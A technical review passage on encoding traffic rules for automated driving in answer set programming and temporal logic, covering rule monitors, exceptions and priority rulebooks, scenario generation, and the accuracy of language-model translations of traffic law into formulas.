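over(T)       :- speed(V,T), set_speed(S,T), V > S.
override(T)   :- over(T), pedal(T).
override(T)   :- over(T), override(T-1).
exempt(T)     :- override(T).
exempt(T)     :- over(T), brakes_actively.
no_warning(T) :- over(T), not exempt(T), not sound(T).
```

Here "pedal" means the driver is deliberately pressing the accelerator harder, "sound" means the warning is sounding, and "no_warning" is the violation. The program treats any excess speed without an exemption as evidence that the function was not "able" to hold the speed, rather than testing this directly.

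In the three situations below, the set speed is 50 km/h, the speedometer shows 54 km/h and the car makes no sound:

| Situation | Additional fact | The program derives | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car rolls downhill with a limiter that cannot brake | none | over | yes |
| The driver presses the accelerator harder | pedal | over, override, exempt | no |
| The system brakes actively | brakes_actively | over, exempt | no |

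The second "override" rule matters once the driver releases the pedal. Suppose the driver presses it in second 1 and releases it in second 2, and the speed falls from 58 km/h to the set speed of 50 km/h by second 5. The car is still above the set speed in seconds 2 to 4, but the program carries the override forward and reports no violation. The override ends in second 5. If the car then rolls downhill and reaches 53 km/h in second 8, it must sound a warning. Euro NCAP does not explicitly extend the exception beyond the release of the pedal, but it requires the function to reactivate when the speed drops to the set speed or below, which implies that the function is inactive until then.

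The program still conflicts with another clause. If the driver lowers the set speed from 80 to 50 km/h, the car is immediately over the new value and the program reports a missing warning. Yet the clause on lowering the set speed allows up to 30 seconds for a warning. One more rule resolves the conflict, where "lowered(S)" records that the set speed fell below the car's speed in second S:

```
exempt(T) :- over(T), lowered(S), S <= T, T < S+30.
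```

None of the existing rules has to change. In temporal logic, the engineer would have to edit the formula's premise and recheck the whole formula.

If the monitor loses the pedal signal, it raises false alarms whenever the driver accelerates past the set speed. If it loses the sound signal, it reports every warning as missing. People would soon notice both faults. A wrong "brakes_actively" fact is worse because it disables the check for as long as the car is in use, without any noticeable sign.

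### Regulation No. 157 in Clingo

Klampfl and Wotawa encoded a subset of UN Regulation No. 157 as a single program. The program covers activation, speed limits, lane keeping, vehicles alongside, speed adaptation, stopping behind obstacles and avoiding collisions. Some of its rules are stricter than the regulation. When another vehicle is alongside, for example, the regulation requires the system to adjust its speed or position "if necessary", but the program always requires it to hold its speed and stay in the middle of the lane.

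The team first ran 41 unit tests with values on both sides of each threshold, such as 59.999, 60 and 60.001 km/h for activation. The program passed all of them. Because the team also chose the expected results, the tests can show that the code does what the team intended, but not that the team read the regulation correctly.

The rain rule, for example, requires only that the system adapt its speed to conditions such as "inclement weather". Klampfl and Wotawa assumed that the car has slowed down enough if it is driving at no more than 75% of the speed limit, which is 97.5 km/h on an Austrian motorway. Tests at 97.499 and 97.501 km/h confirm that the program applies this threshold precisely, but the 75% is the team's own figure and does not change with how heavily it is raining.

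The speed-limit rule appears in two versions. The overview diagram defines overspeeding as driving faster than the limit, whereas the list of requirements uses "greater than or equal to". The first is correct because a driver may drive at the maximum speed. Under the second, a car driving at exactly the motorway limit of 130 km/h would violate the rule at every step.

The activation rule has more serious problems. The encoding prohibits activation on an unsuitable road, above 130 km/h, or above 60 km/h without a minimum risk manoeuvre, an automatic procedure that brings the car to a safe stop if the driver does not take over. Under the United Nations regulation, however, every lane keeping system must be able to perform this manoeuvre, whatever its maximum speed. To operate above 60 km/h, it must also be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre, for example to reach the hard shoulder. The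 regulation therefore limits a system that can only stop in its own lane to 60 km/h, but the encoding lets it drive at up to 130 km/h. The encoding's 60 km/h rule would never apply to a system that meets the regulation's basic requirements.

The regulation also lists seven conditions for activation, and the encoding includes only the one about the road:

| Condition for activation | In the encoding? |
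|---|---|
| Driver in the seat with the belt fastened | no |
| Driver available to take over | no |
| No failure that affects safe operation | no |
| Data recorder working | no |
| Environment and infrastructure allow operation | no |
| Self-check confirmed | no |
| No pedestrians or cyclists, and opposing traffic physically separated | yes |

The missing conditions would be easy to add, but some need positive evidence. If the programmer wrote "not failure", the program would treat the lack of a report from a broken fault detector as proof that nothing was wrong. The regulation partly guards against this by requiring "positive confirmation" of the self-check. The program should represent that confirmation as a fact that the car has to supply.

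The encoded rule also differs in timing, because it applies in every state in which the system is active, whereas the seven conditions apply when the driver switches it on. If one of them fails later, the system must ask the driver to take over, and it must keep driving in the meantime. Suppose unexpected roadworks remove the barrier between the two directions of traffic. The system correctly alerts the driver and continues for several seconds until the driver responds, but the encoding reports a prohibited activation throughout.

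### Reading the violation counts

Klampfl and Wotawa then connected the program to Esmini, an open-source driving simulator that includes four prototype lane keeping controllers. The "Regulation" controller follows the regulation's requirements for avoiding vehicles that cut in. "Reference driver" models a typical human driver, "RSS" uses the distances of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, and "Fuzzy" grades collision risk with fuzzy logic. From 29 initial scenarios, the team generated 977 variations and ran each controller through all of them, which makes 3,908 runs. The monitor checked the car every 0.1 seconds of simulated time and counted these violations:

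| Controller | Overspeeding | No stopping manoeuvre | No collision avoidance | Insufficient speed adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 78 | 10,705 | 14,082 | 222,306 |
| Reference driver | 63 | 23,374 | 10,789 | 37,211 |
| RSS | 59 | 12,904 | 5,346 | 3,804 |
| Fuzzy | 76 | 9,889 | 16,694 | 141,892 |

These numbers count time steps, so a one-second violation adds ten. The Regulation controller's 222,306 steps of insufficient speed adaptation amount to about 6.2 hours, or an average of 23 seconds per run. The RSS controller's average is 0.4 seconds per run. The table does not show how many separate incidents occurred or what share of the driving time they took up.

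The overspeeding counts are low because only one of the scenarios contained speed limits. Klampfl and Wotawa describe a run of that scenario in which the Regulation controller drove too fast from about 7 to 9 seconds and again from 11 to 17 seconds. Those 8 seconds are about 80 steps, close to the count of 78 in the table. The RSS controller drove too fast for about 6 seconds and has a count of 59. Each count therefore probably comes from a single run, which is too little data to compare the controllers.

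The columns on stopping and collision avoidance are hard to interpret for another reason. The stopping rule has this form:

```
no_stopping_manoeuvre :- object_on_lane(O), collision_avoidable,
                         not stopping_initiated.
```

The controllers do not report when they begin a manoeuvre, so the program never receives the fact "stopping_initiated". Negation as failure then treats every stop as never begun. A controller that brakes smoothly to a halt behind a stationary car still collects violations all the way there. Klampfl and Wotawa acknowledge that some of the reported faults might disappear with controllers that supply this information. The monitor could also have inferred it from the car's deceleration:

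```
stopping_initiated :- acceleration(A), A < -1.
```

The threshold of −1 m/s² is only an illustration and would need its own justification.

"Collision_avoidable" also only roughly matches the regulation's concept of imminent collision risk. The encoding treats a collision as avoidable if the object is further away than the minimum following distance. Under the regulation, a collision risk is imminent only if braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot prevent the collision. At 30 km/h the minimum following distance is 10.8 metres, so the program treats a collision with a stationary car 9 metres ahead as unavoidable and requires an evasive manoeuvre. But braking at 3.9 m/s² would stop the vehicle in time, so the risk is not imminent under the regulation.

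The speed adaptation column does not depend on any report from the controller, and the same program checked all four controllers on the same scenarios. The difference between 23 and 0.4 seconds per run is therefore probably a real difference in following distance. However, the Regulation controller may not be breaking the regulation for all 23 seconds. The facts have no time argument, so the program cannot distinguish a gap that the controller allowed to shrink from one that another driver has just cut into. The regulation gives the system time to restore the gap after a cut-in, but the monitor reports a violation immediately. Above 60 km/h, the minimum distance depends on the country, so using any single formula is also an assumption.

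All four controllers are experimental and lack advanced emergency manoeuvres. The simulator also gave the monitor the true position of every vehicle, so the counts do not reflect perception errors. Klampfl and Wotawa leave noisy signals and real-time performance in a vehicle for future work. The monitor ran a check every 0.1 seconds of simulated time, but this does not show that each check took less than 0.1 seconds of real time.

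### Using ASP to generate test drives

A monitor only evaluates the traces it receives, and recorded traffic may lack the situations a rule covers, as it did for the emergency-lane rule. An ASP solver can help because it can also search for a sequence of actions that leads to a given situation.

RoadLogic uses ASP in this way. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC* (Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) presents it as the first open-source tool of its kind. RoadLogic takes as input a scenario written in OpenSCENARIO DSL, a language that describes what should happen but not exactly how. In an overtaking scenario, for instance, one car starts 10 to 20 metres behind another in the same lane, moves to the left of it, gets ahead and returns to the original lane 5 to 10 metres in front.

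RoadLogic divides the road into cells one metre long and one lane wide, and time into steps of, for example, one second. In every step, the solver, Clingo, chooses one change of speed and one sideways movement for each vehicle. Other rules forbid vehicles from colliding, leaving the road, or changing lanes in consecutive steps. If Clingo finds no plan that completes the scenario within the current number of steps, it adds another step and continues without grounding the whole program again, a technique called multi-shot solving. A motion planner then turns the coarse plan into realistic trajectories in a simulator. A monitor built from the same scenario description checks the simulated trace, and RoadLogic rejects any trace that does not match the description.

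Bartocci and colleagues tested seven scenarios with ten simulations each, and all 70 matched their descriptions. Most took minutes, and the simulation usually took longer than the planning. The exception was a version of the overtaking scenario in which the overtaken car had to keep its lane. That version needed a longer plan, and the ASP search took most of the time.

The ten simulations of a scenario were also very similar, because the solver tends to find a new plan by changing only the last step of the previous one. When the team randomly varied the starting distances and other parameters, the simulations became more diverse. But some no longer matched the description, and in others the tool ran out of time, especially in the scenario that had already been slow.

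One of the generated drives met every condition of the overtaking scenario but was not a normal overtaking manoeuvre. The first car moved to the left lane and got ahead, but the second car then moved left too, so both ended up in the same lane, as the scenario required. Bartocci and colleagues fixed this by requiring the second car to stay in its lane. The same method could expose loopholes in an encoded traffic rule by searching for drives that satisfy the rule but that a lawyer would call illegal.

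### Choosing between ASP and temporal logic

| | ASP | Temporal logic |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults | exceptions can be separate rules | exceptions go into the formula's premise |
| Explanations | a named fault and the facts behind it | a verdict on the formula; STL adds the size of the violation |
| Durations | counters or stored start times | time bounds on the operators (MTL and STL) |
| Real numbers | whole numbers only in standard Clingo | direct comparison of real-valued signals (STL) |
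| Worst-case time | can grow exponentially if the solver has to search | small and predictable for most past-time rules |

The difference in durations is easiest to see in the stop-sign rule, which requires the ego vehicle to stand for 3 seconds. In MTL this takes a single operator, G[0,3]. At 25 states per second, an ASP version needs three rules:

```
stop_since(T,T) :- standing(T), not standing(T-1).
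stop_since(T,S) :- standing(T), stop_since(T-1,S).
long_stop(T)    :- stop_since(T,S), T-S >= 75.
```

The first rule stores the step in which the stop began, the second carries it forward, and the third checks that 75 steps have passed. The 75 must change if the sampling rate does. Temporal extensions of ASP make such rules shorter. Telingo, which is built on Clingo, adds operators such as "previous", "since" and "eventually" to ASP rules. It keeps negation as failure, so a programmer can combine defaults with statements about the past. Its basic operators still count steps, so the programmer has to convert any time bounds into steps.

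Standard Clingo calculates with whole numbers, so an adaptor has to convert speeds to a smaller unit, such as metres per hour, to distinguish 59.999 from 60 km/h. This works for comparisons but is awkward for the safe-distance formula, which squares the speeds and divides by the braking rates. Extensions for real numbers exist, but they mostly handle linear constraints, so it is usually simpler to calculate the safe distance outside the program and supply the result as a fact.

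Deciding whether a ground program has an answer set is NP-complete in general, so in the worst case the search may take exponentially longer as the program grows. RoadLogic faces this problem because its solver has to choose actions. A monitor such as the acoustic-warning program makes no choices, and its solving time grows only moderately with the number of facts. Grounding is then the main risk, and an engineer can limit it by deleting old facts. A monitor for a past-time formula without time bounds is even more predictable, because it stores one truth value for each part of the formula and updates each value once per state, however long the drive has lasted. With time bounds, it also has to store a limited amount of history.

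For many traffic rules it makes sense to combine temporal logic with answer set programming. A temporal monitor can determine from the raw signals that the car has stood still for 3 seconds or that a cut-in began less than 3 seconds ago. It passes these results as facts to a small answer set program, which applies the defaults and exceptions and identifies the violation. Karimi and Duggirala divided the work in a similar way. The simulator's game engine calculated which lanes overlap and when vehicles arrive, so Clingo only had to determine which vehicle yields.

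## Exceptions, conflicts and priorities between rules

Suppose a delivery van has stopped to unload on a two-lane road with a solid white centre line, and the ego vehicle cannot pass the van without crossing the line. The rule "never cross a solid line" then requires the ego vehicle to wait until the van leaves, perhaps for an hour.

Morignot and Nashashibi (2012), in *An ontology-based approach to relax traffic regulation for autonomous vehicle assistance*, describe almost the same scene, with a furniture lorry on a French street. A human driver would wait a while, check the opposite lane and then cross the line, and they argue that nobody would blame the driver. Their program waits by default and proposes crossing only if the other lane is clear and the car has waited long enough. It represents the long wait by changing a variable called "driver emotion" from "relaxed" to "nervous". They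 based the program on the experience of colleagues with driving licences, so it models what drivers do, which may differ from what the law allows.

### Exception, conflict or permission

Rule 129 of the UK Highway Code, on double white lines, lets drivers cross a solid line to pass a stationary vehicle if this is necessary and the road is clear. A monitor should therefore output "satisfied" when a driver uses this exception in the UK, but "violated" for the same manoeuvre in a country without the exception.

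A true conflict arises when two duties apply and no available action fulfils both. There is no such conflict while the ego vehicle is standing behind the van, because it can lawfully wait. Only the passengers' wish to arrive conflicts with the line rule, and that is a goal, not a duty. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) gives an example of a true conflict, in which an obstacle appears when the car is too close to stop and the car must either hit it or cross a double solid line.

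A police officer can also wave the ego vehicle past the van. Under §36 of the StVO, drivers must follow an officer's directions, which take precedence over other rules. A monitor without a predicate for such signals would therefore report a violation by every car that obeyed. An ambulance with its siren on has a similar effect, because the Vienna Convention requires other road users to make room for it.

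### Attaching an exception to a formula

Manas and Paschke, in *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*, start with the rule for red lights in MTL. With shortened predicate names, it is:

G ((at_intersection ∧ red) → (before_line ∧ stopped))

They then add an exception for a priority vehicle, such as an ambulance, behind the ego vehicle:

G ((at_intersection ∧ red) → ((before_line ∧ stopped) ∨ (priority_behind ∧ crosses_line)))

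The framework stores each formula as a tree, with predicates as the leaves and operators at the branching points. Adding the exception replaces the condition "stopped before the line" with an "or" that has the old condition and the exception as its two branches. An exception to the exception would go one level further down. A later survey by Manas and colleagues illustrates the framework with a solid line and a stalled vehicle, but the original paper gives formulas only for the red light.

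Manas and Paschke tested the rule on simulated scenes that they had partly edited by hand. In one, the ego vehicle crosses the stop line to let the priority vehicle through. In another, it stays where it is and the priority vehicle runs into it, which they count as a violation. But the printed formula is satisfied in the second scene too, because a car that has stopped before the line fulfils the first alternative. The formula permits the car to make way without requiring it to. The duty needs a formula of its own, for example with a 10-second limit:

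G (priority_behind → F[0,10] ¬in_the_way)

The exception also ends too early. Once the ambulance has passed, it is no longer behind the ego vehicle, which may still be standing beyond the line at a red light. The formula then reports a violation. It would be better to check the exception only at the moment of crossing, and the same applies to the van:

G ((over_line ∧ P ¬over_line) → ((blocked ∧ clear) ∨ directed))

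In the state where the crossing starts, either a stopped vehicle must be blocking the lane and the road must be clear, or an officer must be directing the car across. The formula does not require the car to return to its lane afterwards, so the return needs another rule with a time limit.

In ASP, the line rule is the default and each exception is a separate rule:

```
violation(line) :- starts_crossing, not may_cross.
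may_cross       :- blocked_by(V), clear, not queueing(V).
may_cross       :- directed.
```

The condition "not queueing(V)" is needed because a van waiting at a red light is also stationary. Without it, the ego vehicle could overtake the whole queue. The formula's predicate "blocked" must also exclude queues. "Clear" must mean that the sensor data shows enough empty road, because the van may be hiding an oncoming car. *AUTO-DISCERN* (2021), a catalogue of 35 driving rules in a variant of ASP, has a similar structure, with default rules for choosing an action and a separate predicate for reasons not to take it.

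### What a modular form changes

A single temporal formula can include a few exceptions, but each exception may or may not apply, so each one added doubles the number of combinations. Ten exceptions give 1,024 combinations. Halder and colleagues describe listing every combination of conflicting rules in advance as cumbersome and often intractable.

With separate rules, the program can report whether the van or the officer justified the crossing. An engineer can also remove the British exception when the car leaves the United Kingdom. But the exceptions can still interact. If the van is blocking the lane, the road is clear and an officer signals the ego vehicle to wait, the program above still derives "may_cross" because of the van.

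Defeasible logic handles such cases with an explicit ranking of rules. A paper in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) applies a version with obligations and permissions to traffic rules. For the van, the rules could be:

```
r1: solid line                         => crossing forbidden
r2: stationary vehicle, clear road     => crossing permitted
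r3: officer signals the car to wait    => crossing forbidden
r2 > r1,  r3 > r2
```

The last line means that r2 overrides r1 and r3 overrides r2. If the engineer forgets to rank two conflicting rules, the logic draws neither conclusion. The result is a missing verdict, which is easier to notice than a wrong one.

### Ranking rules by importance

Exceptions cover only foreseen situations. In others, a planner needs a way to choose between options that each break some rule. Censi and colleagues developed rulebooks for this purpose at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company. In a rulebook, each rule assigns a number to every possible course of events. Zero means full compliance, and higher numbers mean worse violations. For a speed rule, the number might be the time spent above the limit multiplied by the largest excess. No course of events is ruled out, so the car can still choose the least bad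 option when all of them are bad.

The rulebook also ranks the rules, though not necessarily all of them. One trajectory is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, there is a higher-ranked rule that it violates less.

Censi and colleagues apply this to a stationary vehicle in the lane. They rank getting past it highest and a short path lowest, with lane keeping and minimum clearance in between and no order between those two. Stopping behind the vehicle is then the worst option, but the rulebook does not determine whether the car should squeeze past within the lane or cross the boundary. In planning tests for a Renault Zoe, the car squeezed past when the team ranked lane keeping above clearance, and crossed the boundary when they ranked clearance higher.

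Their production software had about 15 rules. They estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. A new rule is certain to preserve all existing preferences only if it ranks below all the others.

### A worked example

Suppose that the lane is just wide enough to squeeze past the van. The planner considers three trajectories and two rules, one on clearance from the van and one on the solid line. In the weighted sums, each second over the line costs 1 point, and the cost per centimetre of missing clearance varies:

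| Trajectory | Clearance too small by | Time over the line | Sum at 0.05 per cm | Sum at 0.2 per cm | Sum at 1 per cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| squeeze | 40 cm | 0 s | 2 | 8 | 40 |
| middle | 10 cm | 3 s | 3.5 | 5 | 13 |
| wide | 0 cm | 6 s | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Lexicographic planning first minimises the violation of the most important rule and uses the next rule only to break ties. It picks "wide" if clearance ranks first, because only "wide" does not violate that rule, and "squeeze" if the line ranks first. The weighted sum picks a different trajectory for each of the three weights.

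At 1 point per centimetre, the weighted sum gives the same result as the ranking that puts clearance first. But if a row of parked vans kept the car over the line for 50 seconds, "wide" would receive 50 penalty points and "squeeze" would have the better score. "Wide" would still be the better option under the ranking. Halder and colleagues identify this dependence on the scenario as a main weakness of weights.

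A strict ranking has the opposite weakness, because a tiny difference in how badly the top rule is violated outweighs any difference in the others. Halder and colleagues therefore sort violations into bands. If two options fall short of the required clearance by 12 and 14 cm, and both shortfalls are in the same band, the options are compared on the line rule instead. Any shortfall still counts as worse than none.

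They also turn the bands into a single score that preserves the ranking. In their example with a broken-down vehicle, collision avoidance ranks first, progress second and lane keeping third:

score = 32 × collision band + 4 × progress band + lane band

The multipliers are large enough that lower-ranked rules can never outweigh a higher one. Passing the van and returning to the lane has bands 0, 1 and 1, which gives a score of 5. Staying in the lane with little progress has bands 0, 5 and 0, which gives 20. The car passes because that option has the lower score. If lane keeping ranked above progress, the car would stay in its lane. In the team's larger tests, which use 12 rules, lane keeping ranks above traffic flow and the schedule, so a car behind the van would wait.

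The usual alternative to a single score is to optimise one rule at a time and hold each result fixed while optimising the next. In 1,750 simulated scenarios, this method took 4.9 seconds on average and found no solution in 51.3% of them. Optimising the single score took 0.38 seconds.

*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) and *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) describe weighted sums and lexicographic orders as special cases of rulebooks. All rules have equal rank in a weighted sum, while each rule has its own rank in a lexicographic order.

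A monitor can use a ranking of the rules to separate justified violations from avoidable ones. Mehdipour and colleagues describe a test in which a trajectory fails if some other trajectory would have violated only lower-priority rules. With clearance ranked first, "squeeze" fails because "wide" violates only the line rule. "Wide" passes, although it crosses the line. To apply this test, the monitor must search for alternative trajectories, so it needs more than the recorded trace.

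### Weak constraints in ASP

ASP expresses the same ranking with weak constraints, which are conditions that the solver should avoid if it can. They begin with ":~" and end with a penalty and a priority level:

```
trajectory(squeeze; middle; wide).
short(squeeze,40).  short(middle,10).  short(wide,0).
over(squeeze,0).    over(middle,3).    over(wide,6).

{ choose(T) : trajectory(T) } = 1.

:~ choose(T), short(T,N). [N@2,clearance]
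:~ choose(T), over(T,N).  [N@1,line]
```

The line in braces makes Clingo choose exactly one trajectory. Clingo minimises the total penalty at level 2 first and then at level 1, so it chooses "wide", which has a penalty of 0 at level 2 and 6 at level 1. If the engineer swaps the two levels, it chooses "squeeze".

Putting both constraints on the same level produces a weighted sum. With the penalties "2*N@1" for clearance and "10*N@1" for the line, the totals are 80, 50 and 60, and Clingo chooses "middle". Clingo counts identical penalties only once, so without the labels "clearance" and "line" it could merge two different violations with the same penalty and level.

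An engineer might prefer to ban collisions outright with an ordinary constraint:

```
:- choose(T), collides(T).
```

If every trajectory leads to a collision, this program has no answer set and the planner gets no plan. A weak constraint at level 3 that penalizes impact speed would instead let the solver return the trajectory with the lowest impact speed.

### Who may fix the order

Censi and colleagues tested how the ranking of collision rules changes a planner's behaviour. While the car was travelling at 9.5 m/s, they gave the planner input showing two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane. They also limited braking to 3.5 m/s², so the car could not stop in time. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path left more room to brake and lowered the impact speed. When avoiding collisions that were the ego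 vehicle's fault took priority over avoiding other collisions, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving the wrong way, which meant a harder impact but one that was not its fault.

Manufacturers have an interest in how the rules are ranked, which is a good reason for regulators to decide the ranking. Regulators have a public mandate, and a common ranking would make different makes of car behave more predictably. Censi and colleagues worked for a developer, but they argue that engineers should not choose the main priorities on safety and liability. They want national or global regulations to set these priorities after public debate and leave the remaining choices to manufacturers.

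The case for letting manufacturers set the order is strongest for those remaining choices. With 200 rules, most pairwise rankings matter little to the public, such as whether comfort justifies a slightly late turn signal. Manufacturers know how their cars brake and what the sensors miss, and they can correct a bad ranking faster than a legislature can. The right order may also depend on the vehicle. In *ScenicRules*, for instance, progress may outrank rules such as driving on the correct side of the road when the vehicle is an ambulance on duty.

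In some legal systems, a driver who broke a traffic law to prevent greater harm can plead necessity, and a judge, knowing what actually happened, can weigh circumstances that no ranking of the rules anticipated. Courts are better placed to review a ranking than to write one, because they decide after the event and the planner needs the ranking beforehand.

Public opinion could also inform the order of priority among rules. Mehdipour and colleagues describe a dataset of 92 traffic scenarios with crowd-sourced judgements, which researchers used to compare a rulebook with machine-learned models. They report no consensus on how far automated vehicles should follow prioritised rules.

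### Whether a machine should plan a violation

The best argument against planned violations is that other people rely on the rules. An oncoming driver may take a bend faster because a solid line should keep other cars out of the lane. A human who misjudges the gap makes one mistake, but a fleet with the same software could repeat it at every similar van. A planner that only weighs violations against benefits will break a rule whenever the benefit is large enough. Manas and colleagues note in their survey that some people already suggest mild speeding and rolling stops for automated cars. Where a rule is too strict, lawmakers can add an exception, as in the British rule on solid lines.

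The best argument for ranking the rules is that sometimes every option breaks one, and without a ranking nobody has considered which one the car will break. Strict obedience also causes problems. A car stuck behind a van blocks everyone behind it, possibly including an ambulance. Other people may also exploit a car that always gives way. Morignot and Nashashibi report that in 2011 children in La Rochelle amused themselves by repeatedly stepping in front of an automated bus.

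The argument in favour is much stronger for emergencies than for the van. Behind the van, the car has a lawful option and plenty of time, so it can ask a person. Halder and colleagues recommend that a safety operator or an automated verification system approve planned violations, and that the car perform a fail-safe manoeuvre if approval is refused. A remote operator could look at the van and the road before letting the car cross the line. Nobody could do that in the second before a collision, so someone has to settle the ranking for emergencies in advance. Someone would also have to choose an automated approver's criteria for accepting a violation.

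## Drafting with language models and checking the result

People wrote nearly all the formulas and programs described so far, and they had to understand both statutes and formal logic to do it. Maierhofer and colleagues, for instance, translated legal text into formulas by hand in four steps. A language model can draft a formula in seconds, and *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) describes language models as the most common way to translate natural language into temporal logic today. Because drafting is so quick, most of the effort goes into checking whether the drafts are correct.

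### How a model drafts a formula

The simplest method is to show the model a few rules with their formulas and then ask it for the formula for a new rule. Developers usually add some structure to this.

The model can also identify semantic roles before it writes any logic. These are who acts, what the action is, how it is done, under which conditions, and whether the rule requires, forbids or permits it. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule against using the oncoming lane to overtake on a road with a solid white line. Overtaking is the action, and using the oncoming lane is the method. A draft that merged the two would forbid all overtaking on such roads, even within the lane.

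Another addition is a fixed list of predicates. Without one, a model may write "overtake" in one formula and "overtaking" in the next, and a monitor will treat these as two unrelated predicates.

Developers can also constrain the output to a grammar. *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (2025) uses grammar-constrained decoding, which lets the model choose only symbols that can continue a valid formula. Describing the grammar in the prompt is easier, but the model may not follow it. *Grammar-Constrained Refinement of Safety Operational Rules Using Language in the Loop* (Gaaloul, Ghazal and colleagues, 2026) took this approach with eight model variants, one of which broke the required format by returning its rule inside an extra pair of brackets and a code block.

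Numbers need separate handling, so in *ReasonSTL* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) the model calls small programs to convert units and durations. For example, "within half an hour" becomes 1,800 seconds, and 10,000 feet becomes 3,048 metres. Of the paper's 28,880 English and Chinese requirements, 73% need at least one such calculation. The same tools would help with rating protocols, where a tolerance may be in km/h on one page and mph on another.

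### Results on traffic rules

*TR2MTL* (Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke, 2024) describes an early system for translating traffic law into MTL. The dataset pairs each of 50 rules, mostly from the StVO and the Vienna Convention, with a reference formula. The prompt lists the permitted operators and gives two worked examples with the reasoning written out. The team ran each rule five times, took the most frequent answer and compared it with the reference formula by hand.

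GPT-4 translated 72.91% of the rules correctly when the examples included reasoning and 43.75% when they didn't. These percentages fit 35 and 21 correct translations out of 48 rules, presumably the original 50 minus the two in the prompt. Including the reasoning helped all five models. StarCoder, a model trained on program code, rose from 12.5% to 50%. The GPT-4 version dates from March 2023, so these figures are weak evidence of how many rules a current model would translate correctly.

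With the reasoning prompt, GPT-4 made no grammar mistakes. Most of its errors were wrong connectives, such as "and" instead of "or", and wrong predicates were the next most common. A rule that applies "at roundabouts and crossroads" needs an "or", because no car is at both at once. Only the two GPT models got this right. TR2MTL also did worse on rules whose formulas were structured differently from the examples in the prompt.

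Manas and colleagues had already simplified the text by replacing vague phrases with concrete terms. The StVO requires drivers to go no faster than they can control, for example, and phrases like this became terms such as a speed below a maximum, so the model did not have to interpret "control". The replacement also changes the duty, since a car driving at the speed limit on ice can satisfy the new version while violating the original.

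Zin and colleagues left the legal wording alone. They took 20 rules from German court decisions on the solid white line, translated them into English and had GPT-4.1 turn them into Prolog, a logic programming language related to ASP. They compared three methods, all with the same list of 60 predicates:

| Method | Input | Prompt | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four stages | the rule in plain language | no examples; semantic roles, description of the scene, mapping to logic, output with a short explanation | 15 of 20 (75%) |
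| Direct translation | the rule in plain language | 19 examples; no explanation allowed | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Controlled English | the rule reworded in a restricted form of English | 19 examples; no explanation allowed | 11 of 20 (55%) |

Unlike the other prompts, the four-stage prompt asks for intermediate steps, contains no examples and lets the model include explanations in its output, so the result doesn't show which change helped. The four-stage method and direct translation also differed in correctness on only five rules. The four-stage method got four of them right, and direct translation got the other one right. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance more than a third of the time.

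All three methods failed on the same three rules. The first forbids a driver to begin overtaking where the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line, and none of the drafts linked the ban to the lane's width. The second states that crossing the line does not in itself break the separate ban on overtaking. The third lets a pedestrian trust that no vehicle will come from the left along the oncoming lane. The last two rules require nothing of the driver, so no trace of the ego vehicle could violate them. An engineer selecting clauses for a monitor would drop both before translation.

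The model also left vague terms undefined, typically writing a predicate such as "safe_distance" without a number. Prolog has no temporal operators, and the model tended to turn rules like "stop until the light turns green" into prohibitions with no end condition.

### Valid, plausible and wrong

One of the two worked examples in TR2MTL's prompt concerns a driver who wants to overtake and should signal beforehand for t seconds. In the notation used above, with t set to 3 seconds, its formula is:

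G (overtake → O[0,3] turn_signal)

The formula parses, its predicates are sensible and it reads almost like the sentence. But "once" needs only a single state with the signal on. A driver who flashes the indicator 2 seconds before pulling out and switches it off again satisfies the formula. The rule asks for a signal that lasts:

G ((overtake ∧ P ¬overtake) → H[0,3] turn_signal)

Readers miss such errors partly because of the predicate names. Anyone who sees "overtake" and "turn_signal" side by side remembers the duty to signal from driving lessons and reads it into the formula, whereas the monitor applies the operator as written. In this case the error is in the prompt, in an example given to the language model as a correct answer.

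Some reference formulas contain similar faults, so agreement with them is an imperfect measure. One of TR2MTL's sample rules requires the ego vehicle to give way to pedestrians and cyclists at junctions unless traffic sign 205, the German give-way sign, indicates otherwise. The reference formula exempts the driver from giving way where the sign requires it. Because the formula matches the sentence in the data, a model that reproduced it would be marked correct.

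Another sample defines passing a stop line. The vehicle passes the line if the line is in front of it now and no longer in front in the next state. The reference formula is:

cross → (line_ahead ∧ X ¬line_ahead)

The "if" in the sentence runs in the opposite direction from the implication in the reference formula, and a definition needs both directions. The reference formula alone would allow "cross" to stay false while the car drove over a stop line. If a model translated the sentence literally, its formula would differ from the reference and be marked wrong.

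Manas and colleagues accepted answers that differed from the reference in form but had the same meaning. For example, they treated "the ego vehicle is right of the other" as equivalent to "the other is left of the ego vehicle". This holds for two cars driving side by side in the same direction. When two cars approach each other on a road with right-hand traffic, each is on the other's left, so the equivalence fails if the predicates take each driver's own point of view.

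Automatic scoring can misjudge a draft. Ye and colleagues compare formulas as trees of operators and predicates, and acknowledge that this can fail to recognize two formulas as equivalent. For example, "never p" can be written as G ¬p or ¬F p, which have different trees. They report one score for the skeleton of the formula, which ignores predicates and numbers, and a stricter one for the whole formula. The skeleton score would count a draft as correct even if it had a 30-second limit where the clause has 3 seconds.

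Testing whether formulas are equivalent avoids the tree problem, but the reference formula must still be correct. In *NEUROSTAR*, Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) examined four widely used collections of sentences paired with LTL formulas. They removed 18 pairs because the formula was wrong, trivially true or false, or changed its meaning on finite traces. Another 60 pairs had more than one reasonable reading. For instance, "First go to A, then proceed to B" may or may not allow a visit to B before A, but the reference formula encodes only one of these readings. In one collection, 76 of the 100 test items also appeared in the training data.

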